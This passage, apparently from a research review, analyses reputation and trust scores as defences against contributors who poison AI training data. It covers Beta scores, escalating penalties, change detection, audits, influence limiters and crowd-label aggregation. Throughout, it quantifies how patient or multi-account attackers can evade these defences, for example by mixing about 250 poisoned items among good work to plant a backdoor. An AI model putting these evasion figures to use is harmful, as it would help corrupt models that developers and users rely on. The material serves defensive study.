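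Evidence on whether forgetting improves detection is limited, and the effect looks small. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studied repeated negotiations between AI agents, some of them adversarial, and recalculated their Beta scores with four forgetting factors. A factor of 0.9 detected 91.0% of adversaries, compared with 89.8% without forgetting, and both wrongly flagged 2.0% of honest agents. With a factor of 0.5, detection fell to 86.5% and false flags rose to 3.9%. These figures come from logs of negotiations run with a factor of 0.9, so the agents had no chance to adapt to the other factors.

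### Heavier penalties

A false report could also count for more than a confirmed one. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. In its simulations, AI agents compete for rewards, for example by advertising products on social media, and can report each other for breaking the rules. Some agents file false reports to get competitors removed, so the system scores each agent by the share of its reports that a checker confirms. The arithmetic is the same as for training data, with confirmed reports corresponding to accepted items and false reports to rejected ones.

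Their basic rule, RepVote, is a Beta score that starts at 2/3:

score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of valid reports and f the number of false ones. Ye and Steinhardt point out that an agent can keep its influence by mixing false reports with valid ones, which they call reputation laundering. To stay at or above the starting score, it needs two valid reports for each false one.

Tripling the weight of every false report raises this to six valid reports, but the agent can still continue forever. Their preferred rule, EscRepVote, therefore penalizes each false report more than the last. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on. The total penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, so any fixed mix of valid and false reports eventually ruins the score. The table shows how many false reports an attacker can include in 3,000 reports while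 staying at or above the starting score.

| Penalty for a false report | From one account | From ten accounts with 300 reports each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (RepVote) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 428 | 420 |
| 3, 6, 9, … (EscRepVote) | 30 | 90 |

The escalating penalty is by far the strictest, but it gives the attacker a reason to open more accounts, because each new account starts with the smallest penalty. An attacker with 428 accounts that file seven reports each gets 428 false reports through, the same number as under a constant penalty of 3. How well escalation works therefore depends on what an account costs.

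These penalties make a large difference to the earlier filter, with its threshold of 0.9 and detection rate of one half. An attacker with 1,000 accepted items can send about 77 poisoned items before losing access if each rejection counts three times, and about 17 if the penalty escalates. Under the escalating rule, an attacker who keeps sending poisoned items eventually loses access at any detection rate above zero.

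The same is true of honest contributors, because the rule treats every rejection alike. Under EscRepVote's formula, someone whose work fails 1% of the time drops below the starting score after about 3,200 items. At a 5% failure rate, this happens after only about 107. A platform could let penalties expire or raise them only when the failure rate exceeds what is normal for the task, but either change would again let the patient attacker get some bad work through. AER, the system that Salehi-Abari and White favour, has a similar rule. After every bad act, the con man needs more good acts than before to regain his score, and this number grows without limit.

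In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, EscRepVote outperformed RepVote in 10 of 12 combinations of environment and attacker. They also tried removing any agent whose report the checker rejected. This worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the reporting system, but in one setting it did worse than chance, partly because honest agents sometimes file mistaken reports. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds and half the agents were bad, so they provide little evidence about a rare attacker with a long record. Ye and Steinhardt note that their proofs cover one agent with a fixed strategy and do not account for coordinated attacks or mistakes by the checker.

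### Detecting a change in behaviour

A developer could look for the moment when a contributor's record gets worse, instead of averaging the whole record. A standard tool for this is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which comes from industrial quality control. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (Butt, 2026) applies it to ratings that are either good or bad.

The test compares the hypothesis that 90% of a contributor's reports are good, as for a typical honest person, with the hypothesis that only 70% are. A bad report is three times as likely under the second hypothesis, so it adds the logarithm of 3, about 1.10, to a running total. A good report is slightly less likely, so it subtracts about 0.25. The total never falls below zero, and the test raises an alarm when the total reaches 3, which takes as few as three bad reports in a row.

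Because the total stops at zero, good reports cannot build up credit, so a contributor with 1,000 good reports is in the same position as one with none. If the attacker then sends only poisoned items and reviewers catch half of them, the alarm goes off after seven or eight items on average, and about four of those get through.

Here too, an attacker can avoid the alarm for a long time by changing behaviour gradually. As long as fewer than about 18.6% of reports are bad, the total tends to drift back to zero. At a detection rate of one half, the attacker could poison more than a third of the items, although chance clusters of bad reports would eventually set off the alarm. Such clusters would also eventually set it off for honest contributors with long records, and in Butt's design the alarm never clears. A developer could run the CUSUM test alongside a Beta threshold, which limits steady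 poisoning more tightly but reacts slowly to a sudden change.

The method combines the CUSUM alarm with a moving average of the ratings. Butt tested it on Bitcoin-OTC, a record of 35,592 ratings among 5,881 traders, after replacing 20% of the traders with simulated attackers of eight kinds. Detectors were compared by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest trader, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method's mean AUC was 0.749, and the next best, a moving average alone, reached 0.704. The method scored 0.949 against attackers who always behaved badly. Against strategic attackers, who were honest 70% of the time and most resemble a patient poisoner, change detection added little: the method scored 0.685 and the moving average 0.670.

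Strategic attackers are hard to detect largely because the typical trader has only two ratings. Butt calculates the highest possible F1 score with that little data, where F1 combines the share of attackers caught with the share of flags that are right. For strategic attackers it is 0.451, achieved by flagging everyone who has at least one bad rating. This rule catches 51% of the strategic attackers, but only 40% of its flags are right. The highest possible score rises with the number of ratings. Averaged over the eight attacks, it is 0.883 for a group of traders with a median of 19 ratings, although Butt's method reached only 0.672 for this group.

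Contributors of training data may have hundreds of reports, so lack of evidence should be less of a problem when scoring them. But Butt's strategic attackers follow a fixed pattern, and he acknowledges that an attacker who watches their score and adjusts would be harder to catch.

### Attackers who fail no more often than honest people

Forgetting, heavier penalties and change detection all work from the same sequence of good and bad reports, so an attacker whose sequence looks like an honest contributor's is safe from all of them.

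Suppose reviewers reject 5% of honest contributors' items. An attacker poisons a random 10% of their own items and completes the rest flawlessly. If reviewers catch half of the poisoned items, they reject 5% of the attacker's work, the same rate as for honest contributors. After the attacker submits 5,000 items, 250 poisoned ones are in the training set.

Even perfect cover work may sometimes be rejected, because reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 3% of it, the attacker can poison only about 4% of items without standing out, and must submit nearly 12,000 items to get 250 poisoned ones accepted. Raising the detection rate to 90% has a larger effect, requiring 45,000 items even if reviewers reject none of the cover work. A developer will therefore usually gain more from improving the checks than from refining the score.

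If contributors review each other, the attacker may also be able to reduce the detection rate. *IPEK* (2026) tested Beta scores in simulated networks of vehicles that share reports about road events. Some attackers lied only about severe events, only in certain places, or in alternating phases. When they falsified only their own reports, Beta separated them well from honest vehicles, with an AUC between 0.947 and 0.987. When they also gave false feedback and made up 30% of the vehicles, the AUC fell to 0.682 for those who lied about severe events and 0.727 for those who lied in certain places. When attackers made up 35% or 40% of the vehicles, all three methods tested failed, and attackers often scored higher than honest vehicles.

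### Rare attackers and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose one contributor in 10,000 is an attacker, and a test flags 95% of attackers and 1% of honest contributors. Among 10,000 contributors, it will flag about 100 honest people and, almost certainly, the attacker, so less than 1% of its flags will be correct.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. In his example, 20 out of a million log records a day come from intruders. Even a detector that recognises all 20 must limit false alarms to about one innocent record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. If it recognised 70% of the intruders' records, with the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be right. He concludes that the false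 alarm rate is what limits such a system. In the example of 10,000 contributors, the test could flag no more than about one honest person in 10,500 for half of its flags to be right.

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with flagged contributors. If the developer only leaves out their data, the false alarms remove about 1% of the training set, which may be acceptable. Closing 100 innocent people's accounts or refusing to pay them is much harder to justify. Reading 50 items from each flagged contributor would take about 5,000 reviews, and the reviewers would probably find nothing wrong with the first 50 people they looked at. Axelsson expects operators who see so many false alarms to start ignoring the alarms.

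*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for further signals before acting. In the example, a second flag from an independent test of the same quality would raise the chance that a contributor is an attacker from under 1% to 47%, and a third would raise it to almost 99%. But repeated flags are rarely independent, because a reviewer who mistakes an unusual dialect for carelessness will probably do so again. Waiting also gives the attacker time to submit more data.

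The 1-in-10,000 rate is only an assumption, and an attacker with many accounts changes it. If one party controls 100 of the 10,000 accounts, the same test will flag 95 of them along with 99 honest ones, so nearly half of the flags are right. But the attacker would probably also give each account less to do, which would make the accounts harder to detect, and the test would then flag fewer than 95% of them.

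### Random audits

Reviewing every item is often too expensive, so a developer might check a random 1%. If the check catches half of the poisoned items in that sample, each poisoned item has a 1 in 200 chance of being found. The probability of missing all 250 is 0.995 to the power of 250, or 29%. The developer would have to check about 2.4% of all items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned item, or about 12% if the check caught only a tenth of the poisoned items sampled.

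Partial audits also change the dilution formula. If a platform treats unchecked items as good, as some may, the detection rate in the formula is the 1-in-200 chance of discovery, far below the 10% needed for the score to react. Counting only the audited items works better. A contributor with 1,000 honest items then has about ten good reports and a score of 11/12. One bad report lowers this to 11/13, or 0.85, below the threshold. The attacker can expect to send about 200 poisoned items before that happens, nearly as many as when reviewers checked everything and the long record protected the account. With 10,000 honest items, the record holds about 100 good reports, and the attacker can expect to send about 2,400 poisoned items before losing access.

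The developer's response to finding a poisoned item therefore matters more than how much the discovery lowers the score. Suppose an account has sent 1,000 honest items and 250 poisoned ones. If an auditor recognises one item as a deliberate attack, the developer can remove everything from the account. If the item might be an honest mistake, the auditor can check another 20 from the account, which gives an 88% chance of finding at least one more poisoned item. The only contributor record this requires is a reliable link between each item and its sender. It works best when the attacker uses few accounts. If 50 accounts have sent five poisoned items each, removing everything from one of them leaves 245 poisoned items in the training set.

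## Mathematical guarantees and what they cost

An attacker's record can look just like an honest contributor's, so some theorists design systems that limit the harm any one account can do, rather than trying to tell the two apart. Most of this work is about recommendations and online marketplaces, and it is unclear whether the guarantees hold for trained models.

### Capping harm by past help

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami had introduced a year earlier. It is meant for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict whether a user will like a film, an article or a product. People try to manipulate these systems. For example, a side market in paid votes developed around the news site Digg.

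The limiter makes predictions for one user, the target, and updates them as ratings arrive. Once the target has rated an item, the system can work out whether each earlier rating of it made the prediction more or less accurate. Raters gain credit for reducing the error and lose credit for increasing it. The system then scales down each rater's influence on the next item so that even the worst possible rating cannot do more harm than the rater's credit plus a small starting allowance.

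If the allowance is c/n, an attacker with n fake accounts can do at most c of net harm, summed over all items. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. The guarantee holds regardless of how many raters are honest.

In a simplified version, the prediction for every item starts at 0.5, and the target's verdict is 1 for good and 0 for bad. The error is the square of the difference, so it starts at 0.25. With c = 1 and n = 100, each new account has an allowance of 0.01. If a new account rates an item as good, trusting the rating fully would move the prediction to 1, and the error would rise by 0.75 if the target judged the item bad. The system therefore moves the prediction only to 0.51. If the rating turns out to be right, the error falls by almost 0.01 and the account's allowance nearly doubles. The table shows the results for an account that is always right.

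| Item | Allowance before the rating | Prediction after the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.249 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.628 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.874 | 1.00 |

Now suppose the account belongs to a patient attacker, who lies about the ninth item. The lie has full effect and adds 0.75 to the error. But the first eight ratings had removed 0.86, so the target's error is still slightly lower than if the account had never existed, and the guarantee holds. The attacker can also do this again. At full influence, each correct rating removes 0.25 of error, so three of them offset one lie.

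Resnick and Sami point out that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly. But a rater who wants to promote one particular item needs influence only once.

To apply the limiter to training data, a developer could treat each submission as a claim that the item is good. The contributor would earn one unit of credit for an accepted item and lose a set penalty for a rejected one. Ideally the penalty would equal the harm that a poisoned item does, which might be thousands of units. But an honest contributor with a 5% rejection rate earns only 19 units for each rejection, so a penalty above 19 would eventually use up their credit. With a penalty of 19, an attacker needs 19 good items to offset each poisoned one that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch only half of the poisoned items and the other half earn credit as good work, the attacker needs only nine good items per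 poisoned one. The plain Beta score also lets attackers offset poisoned items with good ones.

The guarantee also assumes that the truth about an item later becomes known. People who have watched a film know whether they liked it, but a developer who has trained on a poisoned item may never learn that it was poisoned.

Another assumption is that the system can measure harm one prediction at a time. Resnick and Sami call their measure myopic because it covers only the immediate change in a prediction, not effects on later ones. They leave attacks that exploit this as an open problem, and warn that these are easier in recommender systems than in markets because the attacker can work out how a well-known algorithm will respond. Backdoors are a more extreme case. If planting one takes about 250 documents, each document alone may change almost nothing, so a system that lowers contributors' reputations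 based on immediate effects would barely penalize the attacker.

### Discarded information and unlimited accounts

Resnick and Sami also measure how much useful information the limiter discards, because a recommender that ignored every rating would be perfectly secure but useless. In the example, a rater who is always right could have removed 0.25 of error from each item, or 2.0 over the first eight, but the limits reduced this to 0.86, a loss of 1.14. If the system has to withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the same rater reaches full influence at the 16th item instead of the ninth, and the loss rises to 2.79.

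In general, each honest rater's loss is at most a constant multiple of log(n/c), so protecting against many more fake accounts adds fairly little to it. In the example, withstanding a hundred times as many fake accounts keeps each honest rater on probation for seven more items.

*The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from every genuine rater.

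The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. About one of them will get the first ten right by luck, so ten correct answers are not enough to earn trust. Against a million accounts, even 20 would not be enough. If the attacker can create unlimited accounts, some will match any record an honest person could build, so the system has to ignore everyone. Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of Sybil accounts.

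The same reasoning applies to contributor scores, except that a poisoner doesn't need luck, as a coin tosser does. Anyone who can do the task can build a good record on every account. If a score is computed only from past contributions, something else, such as identity checks, fees or the honest work each account requires, has to limit the number of accounts.

Protection also conflicts with learning in collaborative machine learning, which includes federated learning. *On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) analyses two common families of filter, one based on an update's distance from a reference and the other on its behaviour. Neither withstands a strategic adversary, and under both, a well-protected participant learns little from the others and has little reason to take part. The analysis does not cover filters that combine the two approaches.

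### Bounding the cost of each hostile user

The influence limiter requires repeated ratings from the same raters. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies large communities in which the same two people may rarely meet twice. In each round, two users meet and each decides whether to deal with the other. If both agree, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ, and learns only their own. Some users are honest, but nobody knows which. Christiano compares the honest group's total payoff with what it would have earned if its members had always dealt with each other and never with anyone else.

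He proves that a protocol can keep the shortfall within a constant multiple of

ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3)

where N is the number of users and T the number of rounds. If there are k rounds for each user, this is ρ × k^(2/3) per user, so each additional hostile user costs the honest group at most an amount of that order. The guarantee holds even if hostile users are a large majority and coordinate their attack.

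A central planner keeps a table with the probability that each pair of users should deal with each other, and every entry starts at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm adjusts the table without determining who is honest. It looks for groups whose members would do better by dealing more with each other and less with outsiders. If the honest users were doing much worse than they could, cutting their ties to outsiders would be a large improvement, and the algorithm would already have made it.

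Christiano also covers users who deal with passive resources, such as films or merchants. For training data, the user could be a developer who chooses whether to train on each item, and the resources could be its contributors. Ignoring the constant, a hostile contributor could then cause the developer a loss of 100ρ over 1,000 items and 10,000ρ over a million. The average loss per item falls from 10% of ρ to 1%, which helps a shopper who cares about the average purchase, but a developer worried about backdoors cares about the total loss, which keeps growing.

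No protocol can reduce the loss from each hostile user below the order of ρ × √k, which is about 32ρ over 1,000 items. If a contributor's items help or hurt at random, luck alone typically produces a total gain or loss of about √k over k items, so a smaller loss is not good evidence that the contributor is hostile.

The standard of comparison is also a poor fit for poisoning. Suppose a contributor sends 1,000 good items, each worth 1 unit, and ten poisoned items, each doing 1 unit of harm. The total is +990, so even with hindsight the best policy accepts everything. If each poisoned item does 200 units of harm instead, the total is −1,000 and the best policy is to refuse everything. But then ρ is at least 200, and the permitted shortfall is about 20,000, or 20 times the value of all the good items. Christiano leaves better bounds for rare, severe losses as an open question.

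The protocol also assumes that the result of each interaction is known before the next begins. If many interactions happen at once, the harm grows at least in proportion to their number. A developer who trains on a million items together gets no separate result for each item and learns nothing about the harm until training is over.

Christiano calls the protocol far from practical. In one example with plausible settings, each user would need tens of thousands of interactions, though better bounds might reduce this to hundreds. In the published version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), he says the protocol reaches optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user, but that constant can still be large.

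The damage also grows with the number of hostile accounts, and Christiano acknowledges that his bounds are not tight enough to deter someone who can create many. He suggests charging newcomers a deposit large enough to cover any harm they might do, refunded if all goes well. A vendor might afford this, but a freelancer paid by the task could hardly cover the cost of a backdoored model. Entry fees were still an open problem in his dissertation three years later.

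The dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017), extends the approach to other learning problems. The extra loss depends on the number of malicious users, not the amount of malicious data, so an attacker gains little by flooding the system from a single account. Christiano also obtains much tighter bounds when the system knows how users are connected, for example as friends on a social network, and honest users have few links to manipulative ones. A data platform might look for similar links between its contributors, but someone who bought an account would also get its connections.

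*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives a related guarantee for users who pool their experience to learn which of several advisers to follow. Adding users never makes the results significantly worse, even if the overwhelming majority are hostile.

The model in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (2018) is closer to ordinary training. Each user supplies labelled examples from their own data source. Truthful users label them correctly, while malicious users can send anything. No method can learn an accurate classifier for every source, because a malicious user may reveal nothing about theirs. A developer can therefore ask only for accuracy on the truthful users' data, and a model that achieves this could still contain a backdoor.

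### Curating a dataset with a few ratings of one's own

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a method for selecting the best share β of all the items in a crowdsourcing project. Workers rate items that other workers have produced, and the project's manager rates a small random sample. A share α of the workers doing the rating are reliable, which can be well under half. The rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The method needs no gold items, so it also suits open-ended tasks such as translation, where several answers may be equally good.

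Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they should form one large cluster. If 40% of raters are reliable, there can be at most two separate clusters of that size. The manager can choose the cluster whose favourites best match the manager's own ratings.

The manager's own ratings are essential when reliable workers are a minority. Hostile workers could copy the pattern of honest ratings but shuffle the items, so that they praise bad items as consistently as honest workers praise good ones. The workers' ratings alone would then not show which group is honest.

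Finding the clusters is difficult because each person rates only a few items, and two raters almost never rate the same one. Steinhardt and colleagues solve this by filling in the missing entries of the rating table. Their algorithm favours tables in which many rows follow a few common patterns, since the reliable raters' rows should be nearly identical. It also limits how many top items each rater can have. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have too much influence compared with honest raters who gave them to only 10%.

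The theorem requires each worker to rate a number of items of order

1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

and the manager to rate a number of order

log(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²)

With probability of at least 99%, the average quality of the selected items, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then within ε of the best possible selection's. If there are as many raters as items, neither number depends on the size of the dataset, so the manager does no more work for a larger one.

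This is a strong result for low-quality data, where a small drop in average quality does little harm. It is weaker against poisoning, because a set with a good average can still contain many bad items. Suppose a million raters, 40% of them reliable, check a million items, and the manager wants the best half. Suppose also that 500,000 items are perfect and the rest are worthless. The theorem does not specify its constants, so the table sets them to 1.

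| Permitted drop in average quality (ε) | Bad items permitted among 500,000 | Ratings by the manager | Ratings by each worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | about 780 | about 310,000 |
| 1% | 5,000 | about 124,000 | about 3.1 billion |
| 0.05% | 250 | about 74 million | about 500 trillion |

A dataset whose average is within 1% of the best could still include 5,000 bad items, 20 times the roughly 250 that were enough for a backdoor. Getting down to 250 would take far more ratings than there are items, so the manager would do better to review the whole dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues think the workers could do much less of the rating, but even the formula they hope for would require about 23,000 ratings per worker in the 1% case. They also show that the number of ratings required from the manager is already close to the minimum in cases like this one.

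The theorem does not restrict which bad items get through, so all of those that do could be poisoned. It also defines quality by the manager's own judgement, so a poisoned item that the manager would rate highly counts as good even if the algorithm works perfectly. The proof assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, but a well-disguised item might fool all of them in the same way.

One advantage of the method over a contributor score is that it evaluates only the current items, not their senders' past work, so an attacker gains nothing by first submitting good data.

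### When feigned honesty is not the worst attack

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, compare the harm done by a patient attacker with that done by other attackers. They study advisors who repeatedly answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a seller is reliable. Honest advisors report what they observed, while attackers may lie. In a camouflage attack, attackers tell the truth for a while before they start lying. Wang and colleagues measure harm as the information, in bits, that a user fails to get from the answers. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. By this measure, an advisor who is known to lie every time does no harm, because the user can reverse the answers.

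The result depends on whether users can check past answers. Users who cannot check them never learn whom to trust, so attackers gain nothing by building up trust. If at most half of the advisors are honest, attackers can make the answers worthless by telling the truth just often enough that a randomly chosen advisor is right half the time. With 30% honest advisors, each attacker would tell the truth about 29% of the time. The camouflage attack, which begins with a period of complete honesty, is less harmful to these users than lying from the start because the honest period only gives them useful information.

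Other users can check each answer perfectly before they receive the next one. Suppose half of the advisors are attackers who tell the truth 99 times and then start lying, and the user knows this plan but not who the attackers are. The first 99 answers are reliable, but the 100th is worthless because it is equally likely to be true or false. After checking it, the user knows who the attackers are and can reverse their later answers. The user loses one bit in total, the same as if the attackers had lied from the beginning.

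Attackers do more harm to these users by mixing truth and lies unpredictably. In the most harmful strategy for five answers, an attacker has about a 48% chance of telling the truth in the first answer. This chance falls after each true answer, and after four true answers the attacker always lies. Even so, the answers become completely worthless only if at most one advisor in 32 is honest. For ten answers, the limit is one in 1,024.

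Users who can check past answers only imperfectly fall between these cases. In Wang and colleagues' calculations for two and five answers, the same limits apply to these users if their checks are better than guessing. In the most harmful strategies, attackers tell the truth in their first answer at most half the time, so complete honesty at the start is never the most harmful choice for any kind of user.

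Developers still cannot ignore patient attackers, because a poisoner has a different aim. Wang and colleagues add up the information lost over all answers, weighting each answer equally. A poisoner is willing to give the developer thousands of good items to get a few chosen ones into the training set. In the example with 100 answers, the user loses only one bit to camouflage, but loses it on the answer that the attacker chose.

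A developer also cannot reverse a poisoned item the way a user can reverse a lie. Identifying the attacker afterwards helps only if the developer can remove the items and retrain the model. A contributor who submits 9,750 good items and then 250 poisoned ones could plant a backdoor and still rank among the most informative on the platform by Wang and colleagues' measure.

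## Experiments with crowd labels and hostile workers

Reputation scores are easiest to test on labels, because a computer can compare several people's answers to the same item. Researchers usually judge the scores by how many of the final labels are correct. This shows how well the scores protect against careless work, but it is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who needs only a few wrong labels.

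### Inferring reliability from agreement

A majority vote counts careless workers as much as careful ones. To give careful workers more weight, the operator has to know who they are. Without gold items this is circular, because the operator needs the right answers to identify the careful workers, and the weighted vote is supposed to produce those answers.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate workers' error rates without an answer key. The operator takes the majority answers as a provisional key and estimates each worker's error rates against it. The operator then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to workers with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The full model has a separate error rate for each true category, so it can represent a worker who recognises spam well but often mistakes legitimate mail for spam. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary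 Adversaries* (2018) calls it a standard theoretical framework.

Suppose worker A has matched the answer key on nine of ten earlier items, and workers B and C on six of ten each. On a new item, A answers yes, and B and C answer no. If workers make independent mistakes and both answers are equally likely beforehand, A's answer favours yes by 9 to 1. B's and C's answers each favour no by 1.5 to 1, or 2.25 to 1 together. The probability of yes is therefore 9 / (9 + 2.25), or 80%. A simpler weighted vote, which adds up the workers' past rates of agreement, gives 0.9 for yes and 1.2 for no, so the result is no.

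Ten items are little evidence, yet this method would treat a worker who had agreed on all ten as infallible. A Beta prior prevents that. *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) counts agreement with the consensus as a good report and disagreement as a bad one. If everyone starts with one imaginary report of each kind, A's score is 10/12, B's and C's are 7/12, and the probability of yes falls from 80% to 72%. In one version of the method, uncertain answers also affect the scores less. For this item, A would gain 0.72 of a good report instead of a whole one, and B and C would each gain 0.72 of a bad one.

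The CRH method (conflict resolution on heterogeneous data) uses a similar loop for numerical answers. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, give its two steps:

answer = sum of (weight × worker's value) / sum of weights

weight = log(all workers' total squared distance from the answers / this worker's squared distance)

Suppose three workers rate two documents on a scale from −100 to 100. A gives 50 and −20, B gives 40 and −10, and C gives 0 and 60.

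| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 2.34 | 0.42 | 39 | −6 |
| 2 | 3.01 | 6.01 | 0.05 | 43 | −13 |
| Final | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.01 | 45 | −15 |

The loop ends up averaging A and B and ignoring C. This is the right result if C was careless. But the numbers would be the same if A and B were Sybil accounts with one owner and C were the only honest worker.

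### Simulations in which scores help

Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2014), in *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems*, simulated a requester who needs answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and has sorted 300 workers into three classes by reputation. The best 30 workers are wrong 10% of the time, the next 120 are wrong 20% of the time, and the other 150 guess. Tarable and colleagues report that if the requester assigns questions to the best available workers, an average of four workers per question reduces the error rate to 1%. Methods that ignore reputation need more than 20. But four workers who are each wrong 10% of the time would get 2.8% of questions wrong, so the true figure is probably five, which is still far below 20.

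A further test used much less accurate reputation estimates. In the extreme case, each class mixed perfect workers with guessers, so the estimate was correct only as a class average. Choosing workers by class still beat ignoring reputation, but weighting their answers by class worked less well than inferring each worker's reliability from agreement among the answers. A rough score therefore seems more useful for choosing workers than for weighting their answers.

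In a longer version of the study, *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems*, Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2016) found that a few coarse classes capture most of the benefit. They state that they do not deal with malicious workers, and no worker in their model does worse than guessing.

Burke and Klein simulated hostile workers, who gave the wrong answer about 85% of the time. Ordinary workers were right about 60% of the time. In a first test with 35 workers, majority voting was 71% accurate, and a vote weighted by past agreement was 78% accurate. Three methods based on probabilities did 3% to 10% better than the weighted vote.

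Burke and Klein then added up to 40 hostile workers to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and five experts. Two of the three probability methods, including the Beta version that discounts uncertain answers, stayed accurate until about 35% of the pool was hostile, although their results became more erratic. The weighted vote did worst and fell below plain majority voting when about 30% of the pool was hostile. A likely reason is that whenever hostile workers win a vote, the method raises their weight for agreeing with the consensus and lowers the weight of honest workers.

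However, the better methods had an advantage over the voting methods because they could ask more workers when the answers left too much doubt, and finally consult the experts, whom the system knew in advance. The attackers were also easy to recognise because they lied on most questions. If they had lied on only a few chosen questions, their scores would have been as good as the experts'.

The benefit of weighting is often smaller on real data. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that existing methods beat simple baselines only when items have at most three labels each or when workers are unreliable, for example because they spam, guess or attack. According to the paper, crowdsourced datasets often meet neither condition, and many have five or more labels per item.

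### Attackers with better scores than honest workers

Fang and colleagues tested attackers who choose when to lie. In one of their datasets, 38 workers rated the emotion in 700 documents on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten workers per document. The researchers added four malicious workers, about 10% of the total, and had them target 60 documents. Under CRH, the average error on those documents rose to 93.69.

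This figure is an average of squared errors, so the typical error was about 9.7 points, not almost half the scale. Fang and colleagues measure error against the results without the attack, not the true values.

An error of 9.7 points is still large for so few attackers. The experiment's rules allowed only one of the four to rate each targeted document. If all 11 raters had equal weight, that one rating would have to be about 107 points from the average of the others to cause this error. But the weights were not equal. In a test with 20% malicious workers, the attackers received higher weights than the honest workers, so an admission threshold based on these weights would have excluded honest workers first. Malicious workers who picked ratings at random from the honest range did only slight damage.

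These attackers knew the aggregation method and every honest worker's ratings. That is realistic when ratings are public, but less so when workers cannot see each other's answers. Attackers who saw only some of the ratings did less damage, though usually more than those who chose at random.

Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first sorts each document's ratings, divides them into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages, so that a few extreme ratings have little effect. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most and runs CRH on the rest.

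Both defences reduced the error, the second more than the first. But the second assumes that the operator knows an attack is under way and how many attackers there are, which is unlikely in practice. Fang and colleagues show the recovery for the 700 documents only in charts. For a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, they report that the first defence left an average squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to about 3.8 degrees.

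### Penalising disagreement

*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) proposed a score based directly on disagreement. The score applies to yes-or-no items and ignores those on which everyone agrees, because they don't distinguish between workers. On each remaining item, the workers who answered yes split a penalty of 1 equally, and those who answered no split another. If four workers say yes and one says no, each of the four gets 0.25 and the fifth gets 1. A worker's score is their average penalty, and the operator removes the workers with the highest averages.

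Attackers who coordinate can exploit the equal shares to inflate honest workers' penalties. A second version therefore assigns the whole penalty to one worker on each side of a dispute. The algorithm chooses these workers to spread penalties as evenly as possible, then adds up each worker's total. Workers involved in many disputes are still likely to end up with high totals.

In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) prove that if nobody is hostile, more reliable workers have lower expected penalties under the first version. They also prove that if hostile workers answer yes to everything, honest workers have lower expected penalties than hostile ones only if the honest share of the pool, multiplied by honest workers' average accuracy, exceeds one half. At an average accuracy of 80%, more than 62.5%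 of workers have to be honest. The required share rises with the proportion of true answers that are yes.

No method that uses only the labels can fully stop attackers who coordinate and know the honest workers' answers. A group of k such attackers can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest workers. If each item has r honest labels, they can spoil at least about k / (2r) items. With five honest labels per item, 100 such attackers can spoil at least ten items.

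If the 100 accounts could label every item, majority voting and the Dawid–Skene loop could both get every item wrong. The second version of the penalty keeps the number of spoiled items within a constant multiple of the minimum, assuming, among other things, that honest workers never err. The attackers can still choose which items to spoil.

Jagabathula and colleagues also tested the penalties on five sets of real crowd labels, using six methods of aggregating the answers. Removing up to ten workers under the second version of the penalties improved accuracy by 9.8% on average. Much of this gain came from one aggregation method that had done no better than guessing on one dataset. With majority voting, average accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.7%.

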